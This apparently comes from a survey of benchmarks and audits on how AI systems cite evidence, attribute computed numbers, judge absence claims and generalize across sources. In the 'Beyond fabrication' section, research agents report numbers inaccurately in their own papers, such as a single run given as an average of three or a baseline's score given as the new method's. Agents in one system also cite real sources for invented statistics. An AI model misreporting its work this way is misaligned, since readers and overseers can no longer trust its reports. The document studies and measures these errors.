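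Even with these gains, the system missed between a fifth and a third of the necessary cells in the Wikipedia tables. It works on one table at a time, and Anvekar and colleagues leave sums and other aggregates to future work. We can therefore infer little from these scores about totals or about figures from two separate reports.

*VITAB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) simplified the task by giving models the correct answer and asking only for the coordinates of the supporting cells. Models could cite a sum as a spreadsheet formula such as SUM(C3:C10). The researchers presented the tables as images, as Markdown text (rows and columns marked with simple symbols) and as JSON text (nested lists).

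| Percentage correct | Image | Markdown | JSON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering the question (average of four small models) | 48.7 | 55.1 | 55.2 |
| Citing cells for a given answer (same models) | 33.9 | 25.6 | 0.9 |
| Citing cells for a given answer (Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning step by step) | 70.1 | 59.0 | 1.0 |

The small models have about four billion parameters each. On images, they chose the right row 61% of the time and the right column 44% of the time. In Markdown the gap was wider, at 72% and 30%. A wrong column often means the wrong year or measure, a role error that can go unnoticed when the number matches.

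The scores for JSON are suspiciously low. Models of every size scored close to zero, although they answered questions about the same tables as well in JSON as in Markdown. They also found the right column far more often than the right row, the reverse of the pattern in the other formats. They may have identified the relevant value but failed to convert its position in a nested list into a row number.

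This test used only open models with at most 38 billion parameters. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) included larger commercial models and asked them to mark the region of a PDF that supports each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.1 out of 100 for its answers and 76.0 when both the answer and the cited region had to be right. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 and 59.0, and Qwen3.6-Plus scored 85.9 and 17.5. Models with almost equal answer scores can therefore differ greatly in their citations. Only 11% of the questions are quantitative, so this gap isn't specific to calculations.

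### The same number with a different meaning

As a safeguard, a second model can judge whether each citation supports the calculation. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested one such judge, Jev, in *Same-Number Citation Swaps*. Jev returns a probability that the evidence supports the calculation. The researchers moved a citation from one cell to another that contains the same number.

In one example, the question is how Intel's cumulative return compared with that of a technology index in 2010. The calculation is 157 / 191, or 0.82. The index also stood at 191 in 2011, so moving the citation to the 2011 column makes it refer to the wrong year without changing the quotation, the formula or the result. A program that only compares numbers can't detect the error.

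The first set had six swaps that changed the number's meaning. Jev accepted four of them at a cutoff of 0.8, some with a probability near 0.95. The set also had six harmless swaps, in which the second cell supports the same fact (for instance, one year's closing balance can be the next year's opening balance). Jev rejected two.

A second set used 36 new pages and labels from a reviewer outside the research team. Jev accepted only 2 of 15 swaps that made the evidence wrong, but it also rejected 25 of the 53 sets of citations that the reviewer considered valid. A judge that strict will catch many bad citations just because it rejects so many. When the researchers repeated the column heading next to each citation, Jev rejected all 15 bad swaps and 24 of the 53 valid sets. These are small, constructed sets, so they don't show how often such errors occur in practice.

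### Misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents

Research agents run experiments and then write papers about them, so they have many chances to attach a real number to the wrong result. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues examined papers that nine agents had written on open scientific problems. The agents' working files were public, so the researchers could look for where each number came from.

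Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers and set aside 45 that were not reported results. The files supported 158 of the remaining 211 but not the other 53. Of those 53, 47 appeared somewhere in the files as the value of something else. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers appear in the files this way.

Some papers reported a standard deviation as an error rate, or the result of a single run as the average of three. One reported the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as the proposed method's. Another reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only matching number in the files was the time a step took, 1.57 seconds.

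That last case may be coincidence, which is common in such large collections of files. When the researchers altered reported numbers slightly so that they were certainly wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched a value somewhere in the files. A number that an agent invented would therefore usually look like a real one put in the wrong place. The 81% is good evidence that searching for a value won't expose these errors, but weaker evidence that the agents had mixed up real results.

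Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in the files. To guard against coincidence, the match must also score higher than the matches for ten slightly altered versions of the number. The program approved 85 of the 211 numbers, 78 of them correctly. Claude Opus 5.5, given the labeling guide and the three best-matching entries, recognized 95% of the supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. The program accepted 7 of the unsupported ones. Most of the numbers the program did not approve were supported, so a designer should send unapproved numbers to a person for review instead of deleting them.

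### Formulas that a program can run

One way to avoid calculation errors is to write the formula as a program that a computer can run. FinQA, a 2021 dataset of questions about financial reports, supplied a small program with each answer. For the library, such a program would subtract 48,000 from 54,000 and divide the result by 48,000. In later methods, the language model wrote the program and ordinary software did the arithmetic.

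In Xu and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1-mini answered 96 FinQA questions twice, each time giving its inputs, the operation and its own result. The model's results were right in 159 of 192 cases, compared with 170 when software carried out the operation on the same inputs. But in 27 of those 170 cases, the cited evidence was labeled as not supplying the inputs in the roles that the question required. Independent reviewers have not fully confirmed these labels.

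Running a program confirms that a given formula and inputs produce a given number, but not that they are the right formula and inputs for the question. A program that divides by 54,000 runs without an error and returns 11.1% every time, even if 54,000 is the wrong divisor.

Some systems keep the formula attached to the result so that people can inspect it. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook used by humans* (2026) describes a notebook, shared by researchers and AI agents, that stores a source record with each value. Software regularly repeats the stored calculations on the raw files and reports any discrepancy. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (2026) applies a similar idea to scholarly articles, so that readers can trace a claim in the text to its data. Both systems make a wrong input easier to find, but someone still has to recognize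 that it is wrong.

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, try to automate that judgment for company filings. Companies attach machine-readable tags to the figures in these filings to identify each figure's concept, period and unit. VeriFin uses the tags to find the inputs without relying on the answer it is checking. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions. The tags can also specify which items make up a subtotal and whether to add or subtract them. For Apple's operating expenses in 2025, the two items are $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration, which add up to $62,151 million. A solver then checks the answer against the computed result, and VeriFin accepts the answer, rejects it or gives no verdict.

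In tests with six answering models and three sets of questions, VeriFin accepted no answer that was known to be wrong. On 600 answers from the open model Qwen3-30B, a language model judge accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 right ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 right ones. The questions in that test suit VeriFin unusually well, because Hall and colleagues built them from the same kind of tagged relationships that VeriFin uses. On GPT-5.5's answers to 403 questions from another dataset, VeriFin gave no verdict 80 times and rejected 28 correct answers.

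Some of the false rejections happened because VeriFin chose the wrong inputs. In one case it compared a correct answer for the 2025 fiscal year with figures for 2026, and rejected the answer even though its own arithmetic was correct. Documents like the library's annual reports usually have no such tags, so a language model would have to assign the roles itself.

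## Controlled tests: claims that something is absent

A computed number has inputs that a reader can look up, but a claim of absence may have none. The council minutes in the library example run from January to June 2025 and contain nothing about closing a library. A system that has to answer "Did the council discuss closure in 2025?" could make three different claims:

1. *The minutes do not mention closure.* This is about a set of documents. Anyone can check it by reading them all, and here it is true.
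2. *We searched the minutes and found no mention of closure.* This is about what somebody did. It can be true even if the minutes do mention the subject, because a search for "closure" would miss a proposal to "shut" a branch.
3. *The council did not discuss closure in 2025.* This is about events, and the minutes are only evidence for it.

Inferring the first claim from the second requires a good search, and inferring the third from the first requires a source that would have mentioned the event. For January to June, the third claim is reasonable if the clerk records every subject the council takes up. For July to December, the minutes give it no support, however carefully someone reads them.

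### Open and closed readings of a record

Anything that a record neither states nor implies is false under a *closed-world* reading and unknown under an *open-world* reading. Airline staff read a passenger list as closed, so they conclude that someone who isn't on it has no seat. A phone's contact list is an open record, since plenty of people exist who aren't in it.

Many records are complete for some kinds of facts but not others. They need a *local closed-world* reading, in which a missing fact counts as false only where the record is complete. Council minutes may record every vote but not every remark. GopherCite's example "No US President was ever an AI researcher" is similar because the list of presidents is complete but their biographies don't mention every job.

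*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether models follow a reading when the prompt states it. In one scenario, a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but doesn't mention approval. The model gets these facts three times, once under each reading, and each time has to say whether "the service may go live" is true, false or unknown.

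The answer depended on the reading in 192 of the 320 scenarios. Llama 4 Maverick got all three versions right in 99% of those, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 in 77% to 78%, and Llama 4 Scout in 18%. This weakness is hard to see in overall accuracy, because a program that always applies the same reading would score 70% without getting all three versions right in any of those scenarios.

The models' usual mistake was too much caution. When the prompt declared the record complete for the kind of fact in question, a missing fact should have counted as false. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 62% of these cases right and Mistral Medium 57%, although both were always right when the record could be incomplete. In a version with one complete and one partial source, Mistral Medium treated absence from the complete source as inconclusive in 29% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Flash erred more on the partial source,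 treating absence from it as a "no" in 30% of cases.

These scenarios use formal, templated language and tell the model which facts are complete. Real documents seldom do that.

### How much silence lowers a probability

If an incomplete but informative record doesn't mention an event, that can still be evidence that the event didn't happen. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some inferences from missing evidence are legitimate probabilistic reasoning, and that the textbook fallacies are weak versions of the same reasoning. The strength of the inference depends on how likely the record would have been to mention the event if it had happened.

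Let *p* be the probability of the event before anyone looks at the record, and *m* the probability that the record would mention the event if it happened. If the record never reports events that didn't happen, then

P(event | no mention) = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + 1 − p)

Suppose 20 of 100 councils discussed closure. If minutes mention such discussions 90% of the time, 2 of those 20 councils have minutes that don't mention closure. Neither do the minutes of the 80 councils that never discussed it. So 82 sets of minutes contain no mention, and 2 of them, or about 2.4%, come from councils that did discuss closure. If minutes mention such discussions only 30% of the time, 14 of the 20 councils have no mention in their minutes, and the share rises to 14 out of 94, or about 15%.

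The table applies the formula to other cases, always starting from 20%.

| Chance of finding a mention if the event happened | Probability after finding none | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | A record that is complete by definition |
| 90% | 2.4% | Thorough minutes for the whole year |
| 72% | 6.5% | The same minutes, with a search that finds 80% of mentions |
| 45% | 12% | Thorough minutes for half the year |
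| 30% | 15% | Brief summaries of each meeting |
| 0% | 20% | Minutes of a different council |

The top row shows the closed-world reading. The row for half a year assumes that the council discussed closure at most once and was equally likely to do so in either half. Of the remaining 12%, about 11 percentage points come from July to December and 1 from the months that the minutes cover. An answer of just "probably not" leaves out that most of the doubt is about July to December.

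The starting probability matters too. If a budget crisis had made a discussion 80% likely, the probability that it took place would still be 29% even with no mention of it in thorough minutes for the whole year.

Historians have long argued about such inferences. *Revisiting the Argument from Silence* reports Lange's view that they are suggestive but never conclusive, and that each one needs its own assessment. Under the formula, they are conclusive only where a mention was certain. A model will rarely have good values for *p* and *m*, but it can at least report what they depend on, such as the months covered and how detailed the minutes are.

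### CROWN-QA: the same facts with a different scope

A model that reads ordinary documents has to work out for itself whether a source is complete. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, CROWN-QA, in *When Absence Is Evidence*. Every question asks about something the text does not mention. The right answer is "no" if the source is complete for everything the question covers, and "unknown" otherwise.

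The main part of the test has 2,500 matched pairs. The two versions in each pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in how the source is described. In one pair, the question is whether a fictional 2025 conference published a paper with a certain phrase in its title, and the facts are three titles without that phrase. The answer is "no" when the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, and "unknown" when they come from the "highlights digest".

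In half of the pairs, the second source is incomplete, like the digest. In the other half, it is complete but has a narrower scope than the question. For example, the question may concern all tracks of a conference when the index covers only the main track.

Min and colleagues count two types of error. *Over-closure* is answering "no" when the source doesn't settle the question, such as concluding from minutes covering only half of 2025 that the council never discussed closure that year. *Under-closure* is answering "unknown" when the source is complete and justifies a "no".

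The models tested were Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B. With a plain prompt that did not explain the rule, Qwen answered "no" in 37.2% of the cases where the correct answer was "unknown", Haiku in 40.8% and Gemma in 76.0%. Qwen got both answers right in 42.8% of pairs, Haiku in 47.6% and Gemma in 23.2%. Flipping a coin for each answer would get both right in 25% of pairs.

All three models are small or inexpensive, so these rates don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do. With the plain prompt, the models also had to guess what would justify a "no". The prompt that stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning tests their ability more fairly. The next table shows how often the models got both members of a pair right with that prompt, for pairs with one complete and one incomplete source.

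| How the text conveys coverage | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated outright ("this is the complete list") | 94.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Paraphrased ("the official registry of all...") | 97.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Implied by the type of source | 8.7% | 15.1% | 6.4% |
| Obscured by a mention of some other complete source | 33.3% | 75.6% | 61.5% |

The models were almost always right when the text said whether the list was complete. When the text only implied it, they nearly always treated the list as complete. Across the four main prompts, they answered correctly for about 82% to 100% of the implicitly complete sources but only 0% to 28% of the implicitly incomplete ones.

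The labels are open to objection because they come from how the researchers built the test, not from the judgments of ordinary readers. It's debatable whether a "master index" promises completeness, or whether an "activity feed" could be complete. But these doubts should lead a reader to answer "unknown" more often, and the models gave that answer too rarely.

### Why prompting mostly moved the errors

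Min and colleagues tried seven prompts. Each cell below gives the over-closure rate, then the under-closure rate, in percent.

| Prompt | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 37 / 22 | 41 / 12 | 76 / 1 |
| States the rule | 27 / 13 | 13 / 20 | 45 / 5 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 25 / 5 |
| Rule, with "unknown" if in doubt | 13 / 31 | 12 / 22 | 31 / 7 |
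| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 9 / 42 | 17 / 13 | 52 / 2 |
| Describes both scopes first | 20 / 14 | 13 / 11 | 56 / 2 |
| Describes both scopes, with reasoning | 25 / 4 | 18 / 7 | 40 / 2 |

Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" if in doubt halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure. A second look shifted both rates further in the same direction. Qwen then recognized 58% of the implicitly incomplete sources, the best result with any prompt, but it also answered "unknown" for 46% of the implicitly complete ones. It answered "no" less often but was not much better at distinguishing the two kinds of source.

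The prompts that describe both scopes help explain this. They ask for a short "certificate" with three fields: what the question covers, what the source covers and how completely, and whether the source is complete for the question. When a certificate was wrong, a script looked for the first field with an error, which was most often the description of the source (50% of Qwen's errors, 45% of Haiku's and 72% of Gemma's). A model that has mistaken a digest for a full index will apply the rule correctly and still get the wrong answer, so more instructions about the rule don't help much.

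Step-by-step reasoning reduced errors overall, rather than trading one kind for another. Compared with the rule alone, it raised average accuracy on the two kinds of case from 80% to 84% for Qwen, from 84% to 90% for Haiku and from 75% to 85% for Gemma. Most of that gain came from complete sources and from incomplete ones that the text described clearly. But Qwen got 11 points worse at recognizing sources that were complete only for too narrow a scope.

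### The test on real documents

The second part of CROWN-QA uses real conference proceedings and drug labels, in 533 sets of three versions. For the proceedings, the question covers two collections of papers. The model sees all the titles from both, all the titles from only one, or a selection of titles from both. Only the first version justifies answering "no".

The models again had more trouble with incomplete lists (the selections) than with complete lists whose scope was too narrow (the single collections). With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" for 98% of the single collections but only 28% of the selections. The figures were 94% and 3% for Gemma, and 100% and 67% for Qwen. The selections were not easier in any of the 15 combinations of model and prompt.

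The one good result came from prompting Qwen to describe both scopes first. It was then right at least 91% of the time on all three versions, whereas with the rule alone it had answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings. The same prompt raised Gemma's accuracy on the single collections from 0% to 99%, but Gemma still recognized only 2% of the selections, so the prompt isn't a general solution.

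The drug labels show how much an explicit notice helps. Their incomplete version is the "Highlights" page, which warns that it does not include all the information needed to use the drug. With step-by-step reasoning or the description of scopes, the models correctly answered "unknown" for 85% to 100% of these pages. The two kinds of document differ in other ways, but this result is consistent with those on the invented pairs. A designer who knows that a collection is incomplete should therefore say so in the text the model reads.

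### Noticing deleted text

Even to say that some documents do not mention something, a model must notice what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest form of this by giving models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, then asking for the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to program code. Scores run from 0 to 100, and models lose points both for overlooking deletions and for reporting lines that were not missing.

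Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average of the 14 models, at 71.2. Finding *inserted* lines was far easier, and the three models tested on it scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code.

Fu and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism is the cause, because a deletion leaves no text to attend to. When they put a marker in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3. This is only weak evidence for their explanation, since a marker also shows the model where to look.

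*Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran the test with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, using two versions of the prompt. The model scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, but only 23 to 45 on code. The low code scores came mainly from false alarms rather than missed deletions. The model found at least 93% of the deleted lines, but it listed 13 or 26 lines per example when fewer than 4 were missing.

These scores also depended on how carefully the researchers ran the test. In the first full run, the combined scores for the two prompts were only 59 and 71. They rose to 92 and 96 after the researchers split the work into smaller batches, added checks and reran the faulty batches.

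Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a similar test to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, and found that the models were still far from reliable at detecting deleted lines. Stray spaces inside words, a common flaw in scanned documents, generally made the task harder. A moderate number of stray spaces made it harder than a space after every letter did. A system that checks whether a subject is missing from old scanned minutes could therefore do worse than it did in tests on clean text.

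An ordinary file-comparison program finds deleted lines perfectly. Language models are more useful for finding omissions when there is no original to compare with and the wording differs, but they do this badly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, asked models to check AI-written medical notes against consultation transcripts, using 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. Eight versions of the checker scored the flawed note lower at a rate of 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where guessing would give 0.50.

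Rewording the prompt and taking votes helped little. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one helped more. Two methods of this kind caught 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 3% and 6% of notes. These detection rates are still low, but the same approach can be applied to claims of absence. A system can go through the minutes meeting by meeting and check whether each one mentions closing, merging or selling a branch, rather than asking whether anything in the minutes concerns closure. The reader can then check the answers for each meeting.

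### What an answer can cite for absence

An answer can cite evidence that the minutes don't mention closure, even though no passage says so. For example, if the minutes have a title page that gives their scope, the answer can cite that page.

| Evidence | Library example | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted statement of scope | "Minutes of all council meetings, January to June 2025" | Which meetings the source covers |
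| List of documents read | The minutes of each meeting, by date | That the system skipped none of them |
| Search terms | "closure", "close", "shut", "merge", "sell" | Which wordings the search could have found |
| Date of the search | 3 March 2026 | That later additions are not included |

Only the first of these, the scope, is a quotation from a source. A strict quote-only system could not provide the other three, because they record what the system did. Software should write those records automatically, since a model could list a document that it never opened. Many designers have a database supply the quotations to prevent the same kind of error.

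The list should also show how much of each document the system read. Many systems retrieve only the passages that best match a question, and those passages can't show that the rest of a document doesn't mention the subject. In the counting test described earlier, an ordinary search missed almost all of the relevant passages. When a system searches that poorly, its report that it found nothing can be true and still be very weak evidence that the information is absent. Missed passages can also leave items out of a total or make a research report one-sided.

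A model's own judgment that a source is complete is weaker evidence than a quoted statement of scope. The certificates in CROWN-QA were wrong most often about whether a source was complete. They are still useful because a reader can quickly see that a model has described a "highlights digest" as a complete list.

Medical researchers have an established way of reporting that they found nothing. A systematic review tries to collect all the studies on a question by a method chosen in advance. When no study qualifies, researchers call it an "empty review". This means that the reviewers found no eligible studies, not that the treatment fails or that nobody has ever tested it.

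Under PRISMA 2020, a widely used reporting guideline, reviewers should name every database they searched and give the date of the last search and the full search strategy. They should also report how many records they found and excluded, and cite studies that nearly qualified, with the reason for excluding each one. Another team can then repeat the search or argue that one of the excluded studies should have counted.

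Near misses would be worth including in an AI system's answer too. If the minutes mention shorter opening hours at one branch, a reader may want to decide whether that counts as a step toward closure. A short answer to the library question could read: "The minutes of all council meetings from January to June 2025 do not mention closing a library, although in March the council discussed shorter opening hours at one branch. The minutes for July to December were not available." The search terms and the list of meetings can go behind a link.

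## Audits of research reports: generalizations from many sources

A generalization from many sources depends on how somebody searched, as a claim of absence does. "Most studies find a benefit", "rents have been rising", "experts agree" and "the second method works better" each summarize many sources. Such sentences are common in *research reports*, the long cited answers that a search agent writes after reading many sources, and they are often what the reader wanted to know. Usually no single passage states them, and quoting one that does only repeats somebody else's count.

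### What a generalization needs

In the library example, visits rose at four of the county's five branches. To support that claim, an answer has to cite all five figures, including the one that fell, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the system checked the fifth branch. A system that had read only two branch reports, both showing a rise, could truthfully write that visits rose at those two branches, but it would mislead readers if it wrote that visits were rising at most branches.

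How the system chose its sources matters as much as the count. Suppose 40 studies have tested a treatment, and 20 found a benefit while 20 did not. Positive results are easier to find, so a search turns up 16 of the studies that found a benefit and 8 of those that did not. The system can cite all 24 accurately, and two thirds of them found a benefit, but "most studies find a benefit" is still false.

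Sources also have to be independent. Ten news articles that repeat one company's press release are one piece of evidence. If three laboratories tested the company's product and found that it doesn't work, a count of web pages would favor the product ten to three, even though the original sources are three to one against it. Dependence can be harder to spot. If the county installed more sensitive door counters in 2025, they could have caused all four rises, and a reader who checked each branch report separately might never suspect it.

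A claim about a trend needs comparable figures from several dates, and two years of figures on library visits are barely enough. A comparative judgment needs a common measure, since "works better" could mean faster, cheaper or more accurate. "Experts agree" is partly a claim that there is no expert disagreement, so it also implies that the system would have noticed experts who disagree.

### Checking one page at a time

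In the controlled tests, researchers chose the documents. Audits examine reports that a system wrote from its own searches, so they can reveal failures that those tests exclude, such as a one-sided choice of sources or a detail that one program garbles when it passes notes to another. But the auditor doesn't have a list of the evidence a perfect report would cite, so they have to decide what to compare each sentence with.

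In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues took the simplest approach, comparing each sentence with one cited page at a time. They had 14 models write reports on a set of 130 research questions, although the reported success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30. Software split the reports into sentences. For each page a sentence cited, a program tested whether the link opened, and a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

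For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and 81% to 96% of the pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% passed the fact check. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest in this group and GPT-5 Mini lowest. The three open models did worse on relevance, and most of their attempts didn't produce a cited report.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times a model could search or open a page. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed the fact check.

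| Maximum number of tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The paper describes this as an average drop of about 42%, meaning percentage points. Over the same range, more than 92% of the links kept working and more than 92% of the pages stayed relevant. Claude's fact and link scores at 50 calls, 61.2% and 98.0%, match 30 and 48 out of 49. Its figures therefore appear to come from a few dozen citations each, which makes its decline less certain than GPT-5.4's.

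Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. They may be right, but their method would produce some decline even if the models made no additional mistakes. A model limited to two calls has few pages to draw on, so most of its sentences will restate a single page. After 150 calls, it can combine many pages in one sentence, in which case no single page contains everything the sentence states.

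Suppose a model writes "Visits rose at four of the county's five branches" and cites each branch's report. The five reports support the sentence only together (joint support), but the audit compares the sentence with each report separately. A strict judge will fail all five comparisons because no report mentions the other branches, so one true and fully cited generalization adds five failures to the model's record. A lenient judge might pass all five, since under the instructions, facts that are "consistent" with the page also pass.

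The rule for assigning citations can cause the same problem. When a citation ends a passage, the software applies it to all the preceding uncited sentences. If a paragraph opens with the model's own conclusion and ends with a citation for one detail, the judge checks the conclusion against a page cited only for that detail.

Checking a claim against a single page can also be too lenient. A sentence beginning "most studies find" will pass if it cites one study whose introduction uses the same words, even if that study's author never counted how many studies agree.

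The published scores don't separate sentences with one citation from those with several, so we can't tell how many of the failures are artifacts. Some failures are surely real, since many sentences in any report state a single fact from a single page. But GPT-5.4's score of 16.7% doesn't mean that five sixths of what it wrote was unsupported.

### Checking against everything the writer had

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an audit published in August 2026, does allow joint support. It examined three open-source research systems, in which several agents divide the work. Some search and summarize pages, others write notes from the summaries, and an *orchestrator* assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, since facts and citations can both go wrong each time one agent passes text to another.

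They judge each agent only against the text it received. To check a sentence, a language model goes through these steps:

1. It collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence, from any number of documents. If the passages together don't fully support the sentence, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that came without a citation. If the rest are no longer enough, the agent relied on uncited material.
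3. It looks at the citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the agent left them out. If there are some, it keeps only the passages they cover and tests the sentence once more. A failure here means that the citations are incomplete.

By this method, the sentence about the branches passes with all five citations and counts as incompletely cited with four. In an actual case of incomplete citation, an agent wrote that a billion-dollar investment in AI by the consulting firm PwC was roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The agent cited a press release that gave the billion-dollar figure, but it didn't cite the other documents in its input that gave the percentage, including a LinkedIn post.

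Hirsch and colleagues studied 20 research tasks to find where errors in the final reports began. For each error, they started with the orchestrator and worked backward until they reached an agent that had made a mistake.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report sentences that their citations support | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors attributed to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
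| Errors that are hallucinations | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

In the reports by AI-Q and MS-Agent, then, most unsupported statements did follow from something the agent had read, and the fault was in the citation. Some of MS-Agent's reports cite the system's internal notes instead of the sources, so readers can't check those sentences, though they may still be correct. TrajectoryKit, which runs on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, often cited a real source for an invented statistic.

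The share of errors attributed to the orchestrator is probably too high, because the search for an error's source checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first mistake it finds. If one agent invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. AI-Q's note-writing agent made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator, though many of those notes never reached a report.

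Generalizing from many sources depends on combining documents, and these systems did that much worse than condensing one. Agents that summarized a single page made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit, while AI-Q's summaries of several search results had mistakes in 62.0%. A commercial search service writes AI-Q's summaries, so the comparison involves different models as well as different tasks. Missing citations count as mistakes, as do false statements.

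Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator raw excerpts from the cited pages instead of the other agents' notes. On 50 tasks, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that provided relevant support rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, with no loss in the reports' rated quality. The gain in supported sentences could be chance, since the standard errors are about four points. The gain in relevant citations fits earlier evidence that models cite better when they write from a small set of quotations.

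This method can miss faulty generalizations because it collects only passages that support a sentence, not passages that count against it. If an agent read eight studies that found a benefit and twelve that didn't, and wrote "studies consistently find a benefit", the eight could be enough for the sentence to pass. The judge's instructions also define "fully supported" as meaning that the documents support most of the information in the statement, so a sentence with an unsupported "consistently" might still pass.

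### Building up to a conclusion

A conclusion like "the county's libraries are growing" often rests on intermediate claims, such as "visits rose at most branches" and "total visits rose", and each of these rests on several figures. *HiEviDR-Bench* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether models build up conclusions in this way. Each of its 2,000 questions comes with an *evidence graph*, a diagram with arrows from pieces of evidence to intermediate claims and from those claims to a conclusion. An intermediate claim can have arrows from several pieces of evidence, which support it jointly. The graphs for the hardest questions average 9 to 17 items, depending on the type of question, and have up to four layers.

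A report can earn up to 20 points in each of five categories. The table gives the range of average scores for 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, across two subject areas and two ways of searching.

| Category | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the report as a piece of writing | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| Finding the key evidence and avoiding irrelevant material | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Citing the key evidence | 1.8 | 9.2 |
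| Intermediate claims | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Final answer | 0.3 | 2.9 |

The models all write well, and a reader could not guess from the prose how much of the expected evidence is behind it. The lower rows of the table are harder to interpret because each score depends on the previous one. A report that doesn't cite relevant evidence gets zero for its claims and its answer, and one that doesn't support all the required claims gets zero for its answer. Only 3.8% to 11.5% of reports met both conditions. Even at 11.5%, the average answer score can't exceed 2.3 out of 20, however good those answers are. (The 2.9 in the table is for one subject area, where more reports presumably met the conditions.) The low scores therefore show that reports rarely met both conditions, and they are a poor measure of the quality of the conclusions.

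Scoring answers against expected evidence is difficult because a good answer could rest on other evidence. A language model built each graph from 10 to 25 items in a collection of millions, then wrote a question to fit it. One sample question asks why a model called GenDiE performs well and how real-time verification systems could make it more reliable. The question asks about verification because the graph happened to include a passage about a different system that verifies its answers. Someone could answer well using other work on verification and lose points for missing that passage. Human annotators accepted 97.3% of the graphs they checked, which shows that the graphs are valid but doesn't rule out other valid graphs.

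Sun and colleagues avoid the error of one-page checking but introduce another, since a report can lose points for a true generalization that rests on different sources. Their scores are more useful for comparing models on the same questions than for estimating how often a report's conclusions lack support.

### Independence, conflict and consensus

None of these checks would detect that ten sources are copies of one press release. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this problem. A *reward model* scores another model's answers during training, so that the other model learns to give answers that score well. Most search agents learn from a reward for the right answer, which they can get with poor evidence. Zhao and colleagues give the example of four answers that all correctly say "1945".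 One has two independent sources, another has three sources with a single origin, a third ignores a source that disagrees, and the last cites the disagreeing source as if it agreed.

Their scheme checks an answer at up to six levels and stops at the first failure. They audited 256 real answers by Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. All 256 had already passed an automatic test for correctness.

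| Level | Requirement | Answers that failed here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A central claim cites a document that exists and is on topic | 23 |
| 2 | At least two cited sources support the claim | 4 |
| 3 | Those sources go back to at least two independent origins | 85 |
| 4 | If the sources disagree, the answer acknowledges it | 32 |
| 5 | If they agree, the answer claims neither more nor less agreement than they show; if they disagree, it says which source holds which view | 25 |
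| 6 | The answer weighs conflicting sources by authority, date and internal consistency | 2 |

The other 85 answers passed every level they reached. The most common failure was at level 3, where a third of the answers cited several web addresses that all traced back to one origin. Those answers would have passed an audit that checked each citation separately.

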